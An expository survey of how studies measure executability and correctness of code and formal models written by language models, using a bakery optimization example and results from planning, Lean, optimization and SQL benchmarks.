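# Executability and correctness as measures of code and formal models written by language models

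## Running, being right and matching the request

Language models can turn a request in ordinary language into a computer program or a formal model, which is a description of a problem in a language that a machine can process. Other software then runs the program or solves the problem that the formal model describes. Researchers usually report whether the language model's output compiles and runs without error (executability) and whether it solves the problem stated in the request (correctness). A machine can often check executability in seconds. Correctness is harder to measure directly, so each study picks a proxy for it, such as the number that the output returns, and two studies that both report "correctness" may have measured different things.

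The software that does the processing depends on the task. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a computer can execute, and rejects code that breaks the rules of the programming language. Python programs go through an interpreter, which detects many errors only when it reaches the faulty line. An optimization solver, such as Gurobi, takes a set of quantities to decide, the limits on them and a goal to maximize or minimize, and searches for the best values within those limits. A planner looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. A proof checker, such as Lean, takes a mathematical statement and a proof, both written in a formal language, and checks whether the proof establishes the statement.

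None of these tools receives the request itself. Planning problems, for example, are usually written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which splits them into two files. One file describes the possible actions, each with the facts that must hold beforehand and the facts that it makes true or false. The other, the problem file, gives the objects, the starting state and the goal. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) defines a plan as a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to any state in which all the goal facts hold. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) have a language model write the problem file, run a planner on it, and pass the resulting plan to a validator. The validator checks whether the plan works for the generated file, so if the language model wrote down the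 wrong goal, the validator will accept a plan that reaches the wrong goal.

Lean has the same limit. It can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a statement can have a valid proof and still differ from the intended theorem. This happens often. In *SHADOWBENCH* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the strongest system tested produced code that Lean accepted for 61.8% of the problems, and code that also matched the intended theorem for 11.2%.

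### The bakery problem

A very small optimization problem is enough to show where things can come apart. Suppose the owner of a bakery writes:

> The bakery has 4 hours of labour. Each cake or loaf takes one hour. We can sell at most 5 cakes. Profit is 3 per cake and 2 per loaf. How many of each should we bake to make the most profit?

Ayoughi, Dewar and colleagues (2026), in *DSL or Code?*, a study of supply-chain planning at the software company Kinaxis, divide an optimization problem into four components. The variables are the quantities to decide, here the number of cakes, $x$, and the number of loaves, $y$. The parameters are the known numbers: the 4 hours, the limit of 5 and the two profits. The constraints are the relations that restrict the variables, and the objective is the quantity to maximize or minimize. For the bakery this gives

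$$\text{maximize } 3x+2y \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+y\le 4,\quad x\le 5,\quad x,y\ge 0.$$

The constraint $x+y\le 4$ expresses the labour, since every item takes an hour, and $x\le 5$ expresses the limit on sales. The last constraint rules out negative baking. A cake and a loaf use the same hour and the cake earns more, so the best plan is to make cakes until the labour runs out: 4 cakes, no loaves, and a profit of 12. That 12 is the objective value, the number that the objective takes at the best solution. (Four loaves would earn 8.)

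A solver needs this in a language it can process. In AMPL, a modelling language that stays close to ordinary algebra, the model looks like this:

```
var x >= 0;   # cakes
var y >= 0;   # loaves
maximize profit: 3*x + 2*y;
subject to labour: x + y <= 4;
subject to sales: x <= 5;
```

*SemOPT* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three objects: the description in words, the mathematical model, and the code that implements it. A language model can misread the description when it formulates the mathematical model, or formulate that model correctly and then write code that implements a different one.

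### Four questions about the same output

When people ask whether generated code for the bakery works, they may be asking whether it runs, whether its result is right, whether it encodes the problem the owner stated, or whether that problem is what the owner wanted. A yes to one of these questions doesn't answer the others.

Whether code runs is usually easy to judge, but studies define success differently. Ayoughi and colleagues count an output as a success only if it compiles, runs and returns a solution. They record a runtime error if the solver finds the model infeasible (no plan satisfies all the constraints) or unbounded (the objective can improve without limit). Zhu and Xu (2026), in *ModelEquivBench*, require only that the code build a well-formed model, so an infeasible one can pass. The difference matters when the request itself is impossible. If the bakery had promised 6 loaves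 and still had 4 hours of labour, a faithful model would be infeasible, and the stricter rule would count it as an error. This problem doesn't arise in Ayoughi and colleagues' own data, where every problem has a known solution.

Checking whether a result is right requires knowing the right result. In a benchmark, this is the reference answer, which is 12 for the bakery. Li and Hai (2026) point out in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* that real use offers no such answer. An owner who already knew the best plan would have little reason to ask for it.

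Whether code encodes the stated problem depends on the whole model. In *ReLoop*, Lian, Sun and colleagues (2026) call code semantically correct if its model captures all the constraints and objective terms in the description. They explain this as having the intended objective and the intended feasible region, which is the set of all plans that the constraints allow. This explanation is looser than the definition. In the bakery example, four hours of labour already rule out a fifth cake, so a model that left out the sales limit would allow the same plans but still be missing a constraint.

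Li and Hai's definition of a faithful model seems better. They treat a word problem as a family of problems, one for each setting of its numbers, and call a model faithful only if it responds to changes in those numbers as the text requires. If the bakery has 6 hours of labour, the correct model recommends 5 cakes and 1 loaf, for a profit of 17. The sales limit affects this plan, so the model must include it, even though the limit has no effect on a 4-hour day. An owner who plans to reuse the model when the numbers change needs this stronger kind of match.

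Even with the numbers held fixed, a model can match a correct one in some respects and differ in others. Zhu and Xu therefore report several relations separately, including whether two models have the same feasible region, whether their objectives rank the plans in the same order, and whether their best values are equal. Two models can allow the same plans but have opposite objectives, or allow different plans but happen to have the same best value, so a correct result is weaker evidence of a correct model than it seems. *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (2026) describes four generated outputs that returned the correct number from a model that was not fully faithful to the problem.

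The same work sorts outputs into faithful, unfaithful and indeterminate. An output is indeterminate when the request contradicts itself or leaves open a modelling choice that matters, so that nobody can judge the output without adding an assumption. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, uses the ambiguous request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one reader will expect 1, 2, 3, 4, with a single copy of each number, while another will expect 1, 3, 4, with the 2 removed entirely because it occurs twice. A program that does either arguably matches the wording. Lahiri calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap", and argues that only the user can decide whether a precise statement of the task is the right one.

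The bakery request has gaps of this kind too. Four cakes and no bread is the right answer to what the owner wrote, but an owner whose regular customers come in for bread would reject it immediately. The request also doesn't specify whole cakes, so with four and a half hours of labour the model above would give four and a half cakes as the answer. Stated intent is what the author wrote in the request. Most of the checks that researchers have built test for stated intent, because they have no record of what the author wanted but didn't write.

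### Why a wrong plan is worse than an error message

If the generated code for the bakery contains a typing mistake, the owner gets an error message instead of a plan. This is annoying, but it doesn't lead anyone to bake the wrong things. If the code runs but encodes the wrong problem, the owner gets a plan that the solver marks "optimal". The label is correct in that no plan the model allows has a better objective value, but the solver doesn't check whether the model describes the bakery.

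Lian and colleagues use the term "silent failure" for code that runs without error and returns a solution that satisfies its own constraints, yet is not semantically correct. In one of their examples, an inventory model ignores the shelf life of goods, so its plans rely on expired stock. In another, a delivery model leaves out the hours when customers are available, so trucks arrive after the customers have gone. Someone may carry out such a plan before anyone notices the error.

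The people who find these tools most useful are probably also the most exposed to their errors. Ayoughi and colleagues describe supply-chain analysts who have the data and know the business but often lack the expertise or time to write a formal model. For the same reason, they may not notice when a model is missing a constraint. Programmers can in principle read code, but Lahiri notes that many now accept generated code with little or no review.

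### Two ways for a check to go wrong

Any check on an output can make two kinds of mistake. A false acceptance happens when the check passes an output that does not match the stated intent. A false rejection happens when it fails an output that does match. (Much of the literature says "false positive" and "false negative".)

Zuo and colleagues point out that if the only test of a generated planning problem is whether a planner can solve it, valid PDDL that has nothing to do with the user's instructions counts as correct. Li and Hai describe answer comparison as "blind in both directions" because a model can match the reference answer by accident while allowing the wrong set of plans, and a correct model can fail to match it because whoever prepared the benchmark got the answer wrong.

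A check can avoid rejecting good outputs by passing everything, or avoid accepting bad ones by failing everything. A low rate of one mistake therefore means little without the rate of the other and the share of outputs that were good.

### Why similarity of text fails

One way to grade a program is to compare its text with a reference solution, which people have written or checked and take to be correct. Researchers did this for years, often with BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how many short runs of words two texts share.

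However, many different programs do the same thing. In the bakery model, we could rename the variables to `cakes` and `loaves`, reorder the constraints and count labour in half-hours, so that the labour constraint becomes `2*cakes + 2*loaves <= 8`. Much of the text would change, but the problem would stay the same. Reversing a single inequality sign would produce a different problem with almost the same text. In planning, too, many different descriptions can stand for one goal because, as Zuo and colleagues observe, a PDDL goal can leave out facts that must be true anyway.

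Chen, Tworek and colleagues made this argument in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex model. To support it, they computed the BLEU score of each of Codex's attempts at 164 hand-written Python problems against the reference solution. In the four randomly chosen problems they plotted, the scores of right and wrong programs overlapped heavily, and wrong programs often scored higher than right ones. They graded the programs with unit tests instead, calling each function on chosen inputs and checking what it returned. They noted that human developers also judge code this way.

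*Beyond BLEU* (Näumann, Keidel and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of code translation from as late as 2025 that still relied on text scores. The researchers tested such scores on decompilation, which turns a compiled program back into a higher-level language. They generated 1,024 random C programs, each of which computes a checksum from its intermediate values, and compiled them with and without heavy optimization. A language model from Meta translated the results back, and the researchers recompiled and ran the translations to see whether the checksums still agreed. On the unoptimized programs, the average BLEU-4 score (which counts matching runs of up to four words) was 0.77 both for translations with the right checksum and for those with the wrong one. Across all the text scores and both settings, the correlation with correct behaviour lay between −0.13 and 0.35, with the highest from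 CodeBLEU, a variant that takes the structure of the code into account. Randomly generated programs don't look much like the ones people write, so the exact figures may not apply to other code. The explanation for them should still apply, because it depends only on equivalent programs being able to look different.

The result is similar in formal mathematics. Han and colleagues had two mathematicians judge whether generated Lean statements that compiled had the same meaning as the original problems, then compared their judgments with several automatic measures. With an acceptance cut-off of 0.1, BLEU matched the experts' judgments 55.0% of the time, averaged over six configurations of AI agents. The experts judged an average of only 17.8% of the statements faithful across those configurations, so rejecting every statement would have matched their judgments 82.2% of the time.

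## Checking whether the output runs

Running the output avoids the main problem with comparing texts, because a program still runs as before if we rename its variables and reorder its constraints. The check also needs no reference solution, only the software that would process the output anyway, so researchers can easily apply it to thousands of outputs. What a pass means depends on how far an output has to get before they count it as running.

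### From source code to solver status

Most of the studies in this section ask language models for Python code that calls a solver. With Gurobi, the bakery model looks like this:

```
import gurobipy as gp
m = gp.Model()
x = m.addVar(name="cakes")     # at least 0 by default
y = m.addVar(name="loaves")
m.setObjective(3*x + 2*y, gp.GRB.MAXIMIZE)
m.addConstr(x + y <= 4)        # labour
m.addConstr(x <= 5)            # sales
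m.optimize()
print(m.ObjVal)
```

Python parses the whole file before running any of it, so a missing bracket on the last line prevents the program from running at all. Compilation comes next, and languages differ in how much they check. AMPL and Lean both reject undeclared names, and Lean also checks that the parts of a statement have matching types. Checking ends there for a Lean statement because there is nothing to run. Python accepts almost anything at this stage. If an objective contains `2*z` instead of `2*y` and `z` is undefined, Python fails only when it reaches that line.

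Once the program is running, it has to import the solver's package, find its data and call the solver's functions with arguments they accept. If any of these steps fails, Python raises an exception, which normally ends the program. The solver then has to finish, which takes a fraction of a second for the bakery problem but can take hours for a large scheduling problem, so researchers usually set a time limit. Finally, the solver returns a status, which shows whether it found an optimal solution, found that the model is infeasible or unbounded, or stopped early, perhaps with a workable plan but no proof that it is the best one.

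To check generated code, Lian and colleagues compile it to find syntax errors, run it in a separate process with a 60-second limit, and read the solver status, in roughly that order.

The stage at which outputs fail depends heavily on the language they are written in. Ayoughi and colleagues had four language models translate 60 published problems into both AMPL and Python, five times each, for 1,200 attempts per language. In the simplest setting, with no preparation of the request and no repair, 704 of the AMPL models ran and returned a solution, 228 failed to compile and 268 failed at runtime. In Python, 963 ran, 4 failed to compile and 233 failed at runtime. Most of the gap between the two languages therefore came from compilation failures in AMPL.

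Ayoughi and colleagues also compared how close the returned values came to the known solutions, counting only outputs that ran. Python never did significantly better than AMPL in 32 comparisons across settings, models and datasets, which gives no evidence that the Python programs described the problems better.

### Where studies draw the line

Ayoughi and colleagues count infeasible and unbounded models as runtime errors, which is one of several rules in use. Lian and colleagues report an execution rate, "Exec%", which requires the code to run and the solver to return a feasible solution. Their appendix defines the rate more loosely, as the share of problems with no runtime error. An infeasible model that exits without an error would pass only under the looser definition.

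Zhou and colleagues divide failures into "syntactic errors", where the code fails to run or the solver finds the model infeasible, and "semantic errors", where the code returns a value but violates the intent of the problem. "Syntactic" is a little misleading, since an infeasible model can have correct syntax. When they tested a language model on IndustryOR, a benchmark of industrial problems, semantic errors were more common.

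Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a stricter rule in *Right Answers, Costly Models*, where they test 11 general-purpose language models on EfficientOpt, a benchmark of 561 tasks. They check for Gurobi's "optimal" status before comparing the answer, so a program fails if it finds a very good plan but doesn't prove it optimal.

To check whether a program runs, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, record whether it returned an answer in the required format within 256 seconds. This check doesn't use solver status, because some of the programs they tested don't call a solver.

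These choices can change the score of a good output. The faithful but infeasible model of the bakery that promised 6 loaves counts as a failure for Ayoughi and colleagues and as a syntactic error for Zhou and colleagues, but passes under the looser definition in Lian and colleagues' appendix. So we can compare two execution rates only if we know how each study treated infeasible models and unfinished searches.

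### Two faulty bakery models

Suppose the language model omits the labour limit, `m.addConstr(x + y <= 4)`. The sales limit still holds cakes to 5, but nothing limits loaves. Each extra loaf adds 2 to the profit, so the profit can grow forever and the optimization model is unbounded. (Gurobi sometimes reports only "infeasible or unbounded".) Any rule that requires a solution rejects this output, which is correct because a constraint from the request is missing.

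But the solver status reveals this mistake only because nothing else in the model limits the number of loaves. If the owner had also written that the shop can sell at most 6 loaves, the same omission would produce a plan of 5 cakes and 6 loaves with a profit of 27. The solver would report this plan as optimal, even though it needs eleven hours of labour in a four-hour day.

A missing constraint is harder to detect by running the model when the problem is to minimize a cost. If no cost or quantity can be negative, the total can't fall below zero, so leaving out a constraint never makes the model unbounded. It may just make the plan look cheaper. Lian and colleagues describe an inventory model that doesn't set the opening stock of older goods to zero, so the solver uses free stock and the total cost comes out at about 0.

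Suppose instead that the formulation is right but the objective line has a typo, `2*yy` for `2*y`. Python raises an exception, the solver never starts, and the output scores zero, though a person could fix the typo in seconds. If the typo is in `m.ObjVal` on the last line, the program crashes after the solver has found the correct profit of 12. By this measure, both versions score below the eleven-hour plan.

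A crash can also be the better outcome. In Lian and colleagues' retail problems, the list of products that can substitute for one another is inside a section of the data called `network`. Code that looks for the list at the top level raises an error and stops, which, as Lian and colleagues point out, makes a potentially silent failure visible. Python also lets a program use an empty list when an entry is missing. Code that looked in the same wrong place but used this fallback would run to the end and leave out substitution, so it would get a higher execution score even though its plan was still wrong.

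### Sound outputs that fail

Some false rejections are caused by the machine that runs the program rather than by a fault in the output, such as a typing mistake. If the solver's package isn't installed, even a faultless program fails at its first line. Wang and colleagues required programs meant to use OR-Tools, Google's optimization software, to raise an error if the package was missing. They had a good reason for the rule, because without it language models wrote programs that used a hand-written Python search for difficult cases, which would have spoiled the comparison between programs with and without a solver. But on a machine without OR-Tools, all of those programs would score zero, whatever their quality.

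Time limits probably cause more correct outputs to be rejected than missing packages do. Li and colleagues measured how long Gurobi took on programs that returned the right value. For each of the 11 language models, at least a tenth of these programs needed more than 350 seconds, so a 256-second limit on the same runs would have failed them. In the most extreme case, a correct program by Qwen 3.6 27B took 7,065 seconds, nearly two hours, on a task that an expert's program solved in 15 seconds. A user who needs an answer sooner may be right to reject that program, but it describes the problem correctly. On another task the expert's program took 2,905 seconds, so a 256-second limit would have failed it too.

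Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by dropping every test case that their reference solver couldn't validate within 256 seconds, which left 2,565 of the 4,577 cases. A faithful but slower model can still time out on those. Wang and colleagues also barred programs from setting their own time limits, because language models often added them. A program with its own limit may finish on time without having found the best answer.

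Memory limits work the same way. Li and colleagues gave each program 2 gibibytes of memory when they ran code from five language models fine-tuned for optimization. For the two best models, 257 of 1,122 runs ended at a time or memory limit. Nobody knows how many of those runs would have returned the right value without the limits.

Finally, the request itself may be flawed. A faithful model is infeasible if the bakery has promised too many loaves, and unbounded if the owner forgets to mention labour. In both cases the status is the most useful thing the solver could report, since the owner needs to know that the request can't be met or is missing something. Lian and colleagues count an infeasible output as correct if the reference is infeasible too, so in principle an output can be correct without counting as executed.

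### How often running code is wrong

The widest gap between running and being correct comes from RetailOpt-190, Lian and colleagues' benchmark of 190 inventory problems. In each, a retailer decides what to order and when, at the lowest total cost, given that products expire, storage is limited and some products can substitute for others. Each language model had one attempt per problem. With direct generation, DeepSeek-V3.2's code returned a feasible plan in 91.1% of cases but matched the reference value in only 0.5%, or one problem. Claude Opus 4.6's code ran in 72.1% of cases and matched the reference value in 22.6%, so the model with the higher execution rate was correct far less often.

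Rounding doesn't explain this. For most of the problems, a value had to be within 0.01% of the reference to count as correct. Loosening that to 1% raised DeepSeek's score only to 3.7% and Claude's to 26.8%.

Three smaller models, each with 32 billion parameters, wrote programs that ran in at most 2.6% of cases and were never correct. The execution rate was informative for these models because a program that doesn't run can't return the right answer.

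The problem is much milder on EfficientOpt. The 11 language models produced 6,171 programs, of which 4,602 reported "optimal". Li and colleagues found a wrong value in only 338 of those, or 7.3%. Even so, ranking models by their number of optimal results could put them in the wrong order. Claude Opus 4.6 had more optimal results than GPT-5.5, 478 to 470, but fewer correct answers, 442 to 447. I wouldn't give much weight to a difference of five tasks out of 561, though, and the same kind of swap occurs in only three of the 55 pairs of models. On this benchmark, the number of optimal results is a fairly good guide to which model is better.

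### Why the two benchmarks disagree

Both tests included Claude Opus 4.6, so the choice of language model can't fully explain the difference. Lian and colleagues also ran it on MAMO-ComplexLP, an older benchmark of 203 shorter problems, which gives a third result to compare.

| Benchmark | Ran | Correct | Wrong among those that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetailOpt-190 | 72.1% | 22.6% | 69% |
| MAMO-ComplexLP | 94.1% | 70.4% | 25% |
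| EfficientOpt | 85.2% | 78.8% | 7.5% |

For the first two rows, "ran" means that the solver returned a feasible solution, and for EfficientOpt it means "optimal". The first two rows are the most useful to compare because the same researchers tested the same model with the same execution rule on different problems. The share of running code that was wrong fell from 69% to 25%.

The retail problems are long, at about 2,900 tokens (words or pieces of words) compared with about 459 for MAMO-ComplexLP, and their constraints interact. For example, a mistake in modeling how stock ages affects waste, storage and sales, and usually changes the total cost. The solver status also reveals few errors in these problems. The objective is a cost to minimize, so a missing constraint won't make it unbounded. The reference model penalizes unmet demand instead of forbidding it, so even a version with five times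 the normal demand has a feasible plan, though a very expensive one.

The 190 problems are also all variations on one base scenario, which Lian and colleagues modified in 38 ways, giving each modification five sets of numbers. A language model that misunderstands what the problems share can therefore fail nearly all of them for the same reason. In pilot tests with four leading language models, about 35% of attempts substituted the basic product for the premium one instead of the reverse. That mistake doesn't stop the code from running. The 0.5% result holds for this family of problems, but it is weaker evidence about optimization in general than the same result on 190 unrelated problems would be.

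Li and colleagues adapted EfficientOpt's tasks from existing benchmarks, and experts reviewed every task. One reviewer saw only the public problem statement and data description, to check that the task made sense without its solution. The team revised or rejected tasks with serious ambiguities. This makes a program less likely to solve a different problem from the one intended.

The 7.3% also leaves out most of the failures. Of the 1,907 programs that didn't return a correct value, 1,569 (82.3%) never reached the optimal status. Some crashed, some stopped early, and in some cases the language model produced no usable code. Many of these may also have described the wrong problem, but they failed before that could be checked.

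The share of running code that is wrong varies widely even within EfficientOpt, so neither 7.3% nor any other single figure should be taken as typical. Five of its tasks suit column generation, a technique that adds variables to a model as the solver needs them. On those tasks, 41 of 55 programs reported "optimal" and only 15 were right. Among the five fine-tuned language models, 166 of the 458 optimal results (36.2%) had a wrong value.

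### Silent failures and the programming interface

How a program states its problem also affects how often it fails silently. Wang and colleagues tested this with CP-SynC-XL, a benchmark of 100 combinatorial problems such as scheduling bus drivers or placing warehouses. A language model wrote one program for each problem, and that program had to handle many test cases of different sizes.

The study compared three interfaces. With plain Python, the language model had to write the search procedure itself. With Python and OR-Tools, it described the variables and constraints in Python, and Google's solver did the search. With MiniZinc, a dedicated language for constraint problems, it wrote the description in that language and used the same solver. The table gives the results when the prompt asked only for a correct solver. Each cell shows the share of test cases with an answer in the required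 format, the share with a correct answer, and the share of returned answers that were wrong.

| Interface | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Python | 47.8% / 29.1% / 39% | 78.1% / 63.4% / 19% | 70.8% / 60.6% / 14% |
| Python with OR-Tools | 52.3% / 43.9% / 16% | 78.6% / 70.2% / 11% | 81.6% / 71.6% / 12% |
| MiniZinc with OR-Tools | 33.8% / 30.0% / 11% | 56.5% / 52.2% / 8% | 58.8% / 54.4% / 8% |

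For all three language models, plain Python had the highest share of wrong answers and MiniZinc the lowest. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how much is checked before an answer is returned. A plain Python program returns whatever its procedure produced, even if that breaks a constraint or isn't the best solution. An answer from OR-Tools at least satisfies the constraints that the language model wrote. MiniZinc also checks the model before the solver starts, which removes some faulty models early.

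Despite their advantage, MiniZinc programs returned far fewer answers, and Python with OR-Tools was correct most often for every language model. The vast majority of the missing answers were timeouts, so many of the programs behind them could have been correct but slow. Both routes used the same solver, so the researchers suspect that the gap arises because language models are less fluent in MiniZinc than in Python.

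Wang and colleagues inspected the OR-Tools programs for the twelve problems with the most answers that the reference model ruled out, and traced every fault to the translation of the problem description. For 38% of the affected test cases, the program had omitted one or two constraints from a long description. For another 36%, the program and the checker used different interpretations of an ambiguous output format, so some of those programs may have been better than their scores suggested. A further 16% came from substituting a familiar problem for the one described. One program, for example, treated a shopper choosing among markets as a traveller who must visit them all.

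When the prompt also asked for an efficient search, the gap between returning an answer and returning a correct one widened for DeepSeek-V3.2, the weakest of the three models. Its plain Python programs returned answers in 56.8% of cases, up from 47.8%, but correct answers rose only from 29.1% to 29.5%. With OR-Tools, returned answers rose from 52.3% to 53.8%, while correct ones fell from 43.9% to 36.5%. For the two stronger models, the share of correct answers rose or fell by at most 3.6 percentage points. Wang and colleagues found signs that an approximate search had replaced a complete one in 23 of about 99 plain Python programs that DeepSeek wrote under this prompt. An approximate search can finish sooner, but it can return an answer without proving it is the best one, or miss a valid answer altogether.

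## Comparing the computed answer with a reference answer

An answer in the right format can still be wrong, so most studies of optimization modelling also check it against a reference. They run the output and compare the objective value that the solver returns with the known best value. In the bakery example, the program should return 12. The comparison is easy once someone has worked out the reference answer.

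### How close is close enough

If the output returns the value $s$ and the reference answer is $g$, the relative error is

$$\frac{|s-g|}{|g|}.$$

The output passes if its difference from the reference answer is below a chosen tolerance. A tolerance is needed because computers round numbers, so a correct program may return 11.9999999998 instead of 12. Solvers are also designed to stop slightly early. On problems with whole-number variables, Gurobi by default stops once it has shown that its solution is within 0.01% of the best possible, so two faithful models of the same problem can return slightly different values.

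Studies differ widely in the tolerance they choose. *ORGEval* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) states the rule as an exact match. Lian and colleagues use $10^{-6}$ on MAMO-ComplexLP and IndustryOR, following *Solver-Informed RL* (2025), which trains language models on feedback from a solver. On their own retail problems, they report a strict score at $10^{-4}$ and a "practical" one at $10^{-2}$. *OPT-Engine* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses $10^{-3}$ and adds a tiny constant to the denominator so the formula still works when the reference is zero.

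Suppose the right answer is a total cost of 1,000,000.

| Tolerance | Largest error that passes |
|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 1 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 100 |
| $10^{-3}$ | 1,000 |
| $10^{-2}$ | 10,000 |

If 5,000 of that cost is for delivery, a model that omits delivery but produces the same plan gives a cost that is 0.5% too low. This answer passes at a tolerance of $10^{-2}$ and fails at the other three.

Lian and colleagues also tested the language models with ReLoop, their full procedure of staged prompts, tests and repairs, in addition to scoring the directly written code covered in the previous section. With ReLoop, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 5.8% at the strict tolerance and 11.1% at the looser, practical one, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 31.1% and 35.3%. Lian and colleagues infer that DeepSeek made more small errors in coefficients and that Claude's errors were mostly structural. But the looser tolerance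 added ten accepted answers for DeepSeek and eight for Claude out of 190 problems, which is weak evidence that the two make different kinds of error. On IndustryOR, Lian and colleagues found that 34% of the deviations were below 1% and 47% were above 10%. A tolerance of 1% would accept all of the first group, including any formal models with slightly wrong coefficients.

*Automated Optimization Modeling via a Localizable Error-Driven Perspective* (2026) instead uses an absolute tolerance of $10^{-6}$, which for a cost of 1,000,000 requires agreement to one part in a trillion. The check is lenient in another way, because an output passes if the value matches either when the variables must be whole numbers or when they can be fractions. Suppose the bakery has four and a half hours of labour and the owner wants whole cakes, so the right profit is 12. A model that allows fractions returns a plan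 for four and a half cakes with a profit of 13.5, but it passes because its whole-number version returns 12.

Mistakes of this kind are probably common. In *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), optimization experts labelled 6,292 outputs from 13 language models. They found errors in the variables in 1,126 outputs, in the constraints in 571 and in the objective in 92. Errors in the variables include allowing fractions where the problem needs whole numbers.

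### Three faulty bakery models

The correct bakery model maximizes $3x+2y$ with $x+y\le4$ and $x\le5$, where $x$ is cakes and $y$ is loaves. Here are three ways a language model might get it wrong:

| Model | Plan for 4 hours | Value returned | Profit the plan really earns | Value returned for 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 cakes | 12 | 12 | 17 |
| Cake limit misread as 3 | 3 cakes, 1 loaf | 11 | 11 | 15 |
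| Cake limit left out | 4 cakes | 12 | 12 | 18 |
| Profits swapped | 4 loaves | 12 | 8 | 18 |

Answer comparison detects the misread limit. The value of 11 has a relative error of 8.3%, so the output fails at every tolerance given above.

The model with no cake limit returns 12, and its plan for the day is also right. The owner would find out about the mistake on a six-hour day, when the plan includes six cakes, one more than the shop can sell, and the model returns 18 instead of 17.

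Swapping the two profits is worse, because the plan is already wrong on the original data. The model sets the profit on a loaf at 3, and its plan is to make four loaves. Its objective value is 12, with no error, but an owner who follows the plan earns 8.

So a matching number on one data set doesn't show that either the model or the plan is correct. A grader that has the correct model could calculate each plan's actual profit, which would expose the swapped profits but not the missing limit. Requiring the same plan as the reference would be too strict, because problems often have several best plans. For example, if a loaf also earned 3, any mix of four items would be equally good.

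Matches that hide an error also turn up in real outputs. In the labelled outputs for *OptArgus*, 31.1% of the worst language model's outputs with the right optimal value were still structurally wrong. This figure includes errors such as a missing limit that makes no difference on the data at hand, so the share of wrong plans could be much lower.

### ORGEval's objections to answer matching

*ORGEval* gives a formal definition of the usual check, under the name "execution accuracy". Let $\theta$ be the data, such as the hours, limits and profits of the bakery. Code $\mathcal{C}$ counts as correct if

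$$z(\mathcal{C},\theta)=z^*,$$

where $z(\mathcal{C},\theta)$ is the value that the code returns and $z^*$ is the optimal value of the mathematical model, if it has one.

The first of Wang, Zhu and colleagues' three objections is the one that the bakery illustrates: a flawed model can return the right value.

They also object that the check gives no information when the problem is infeasible. For the bakery that promised 6 loaves, $z^*$ doesn't exist. The correct model is infeasible, but so is one with the profits swapped or the cake limit missing. All of these would pass under Lian and colleagues' rule, which only requires that the reference be infeasible too.

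The last objection is the amount of computation required. Wang, Zhu and colleagues note that a large problem with whole-number variables can occupy hundreds or thousands of processors for hours or days. A grader has to do that much computation for every output, which is a particular obstacle in training, where a language model may need feedback on many attempts.

*ORGEval* aims to establish a relation between models that holds for all data. For every $\theta$, if one model has a best plan, the other should too, and a single fixed translation should turn each best plan of the first into a best plan of the second. If one is infeasible or unbounded, the other should be as well. Nobody can test this by solving every case, so *ORGEval* represents the models as graphs and compares their structure.

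### Trying several data sets

A simpler remedy is to run the same program on several sets of numbers. In the bakery example, adding a six-hour day exposes both errors that did not show up with the original data.

Testing a program on different data sets requires the program to read its data separately. If the language model has written a value such as 4 hours directly into the code, a tester can't change it without editing the code. AMPL supports this separation by keeping the model and the data in separate files. The tester also needs a reference value for each data set, so a benchmark that supplies only one answer, such as 12, isn't enough. In practice, the tester needs a correct model to compute these values.

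The choice of data matters more than the number of data sets. With five hours of labour, the correct model and both of the undetected faulty ones return 15. Changing the profits doesn't expose the mistake as long as labour is at most five hours, because the correct value is then the number of hours times the larger profit, which stays the same when the profits are swapped. Testing a thousand pairs of profits with four hours of labour would not reveal it.

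Small changes have the same weakness. Lian and colleagues changed the numbers in their retail problems by up to 15% to make variants. Changing only the bakery's labour by that much gives at most 4.6 hours, too little to make the cake limit matter. Larger random changes are more likely to expose a missing constraint, but also more likely to make the problem infeasible.

### Database queries

Database researchers have worked on this problem of choosing data for years. SQL is the standard language for retrieving information from a database, and many companies want language models to write it for employees who can't. Benchmarks pair each question with a "gold" query written by a person. The usual check runs the generated and gold queries on the benchmark's database and compares the resulting tables.

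Suppose the bakery keeps a table of orders, and the owner asks how many customers ordered cakes. Here are a right query and a wrong one:

```
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer) FROM orders WHERE item = 'cake';
SELECT COUNT(customer) FROM orders WHERE item = 'cake';
```

The first query counts customers and the second counts orders. They return the same number unless a customer has ordered cakes more than once. *The Stochastic Shift* (2026) describes a real case in which a query without a required `DISTINCT` passed because the benchmark's database had no duplicate values. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) gives the example of a query that should return only employees who earn more than 50,000. If everyone in the test database earns more than that, a query without the condition passes. Sparse databases make this worse because many wrong queries return an empty table.

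The check also rejects good queries. *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* (Zhong, Yu and Klein, 2020) gives the example of a person who asks "who is the oldest person?" They might accept a table of names and ages, but a strict comparison rejects it if the reference answer contains only a name. The rules for deciding whether two tables are the same also vary. BIRD, a widely used benchmark, ignores row order and duplicate rows by default, while the tool in *ParSEval* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets developers choose whether duplicates count.

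False rejections are especially common for queries that call an AI model from inside the database. In a test reported in *The Stochastic Shift*, only 36.0% of valid queries on Google's BigQuery and 25.0% on another system, ThalamusDB, passed the comparison of results, probably because such calls can return different results for the same data.

### Test suites of several databases

In 2020, Zhong and colleagues proposed testing each query on a small collection of databases chosen to expose errors. They used Spider, a benchmark with 1,034 development questions. For each gold query, they generated an average of 94 near copies, each with one change, such as `>` in place of `>=`, a constant that was off by one or a missing condition. They generated 1,000 random databases for each table layout, with some entries equal or close to the constants in the query. They kept a database only if the gold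 query and some near copy gave different results on it but the same results on every database already kept.

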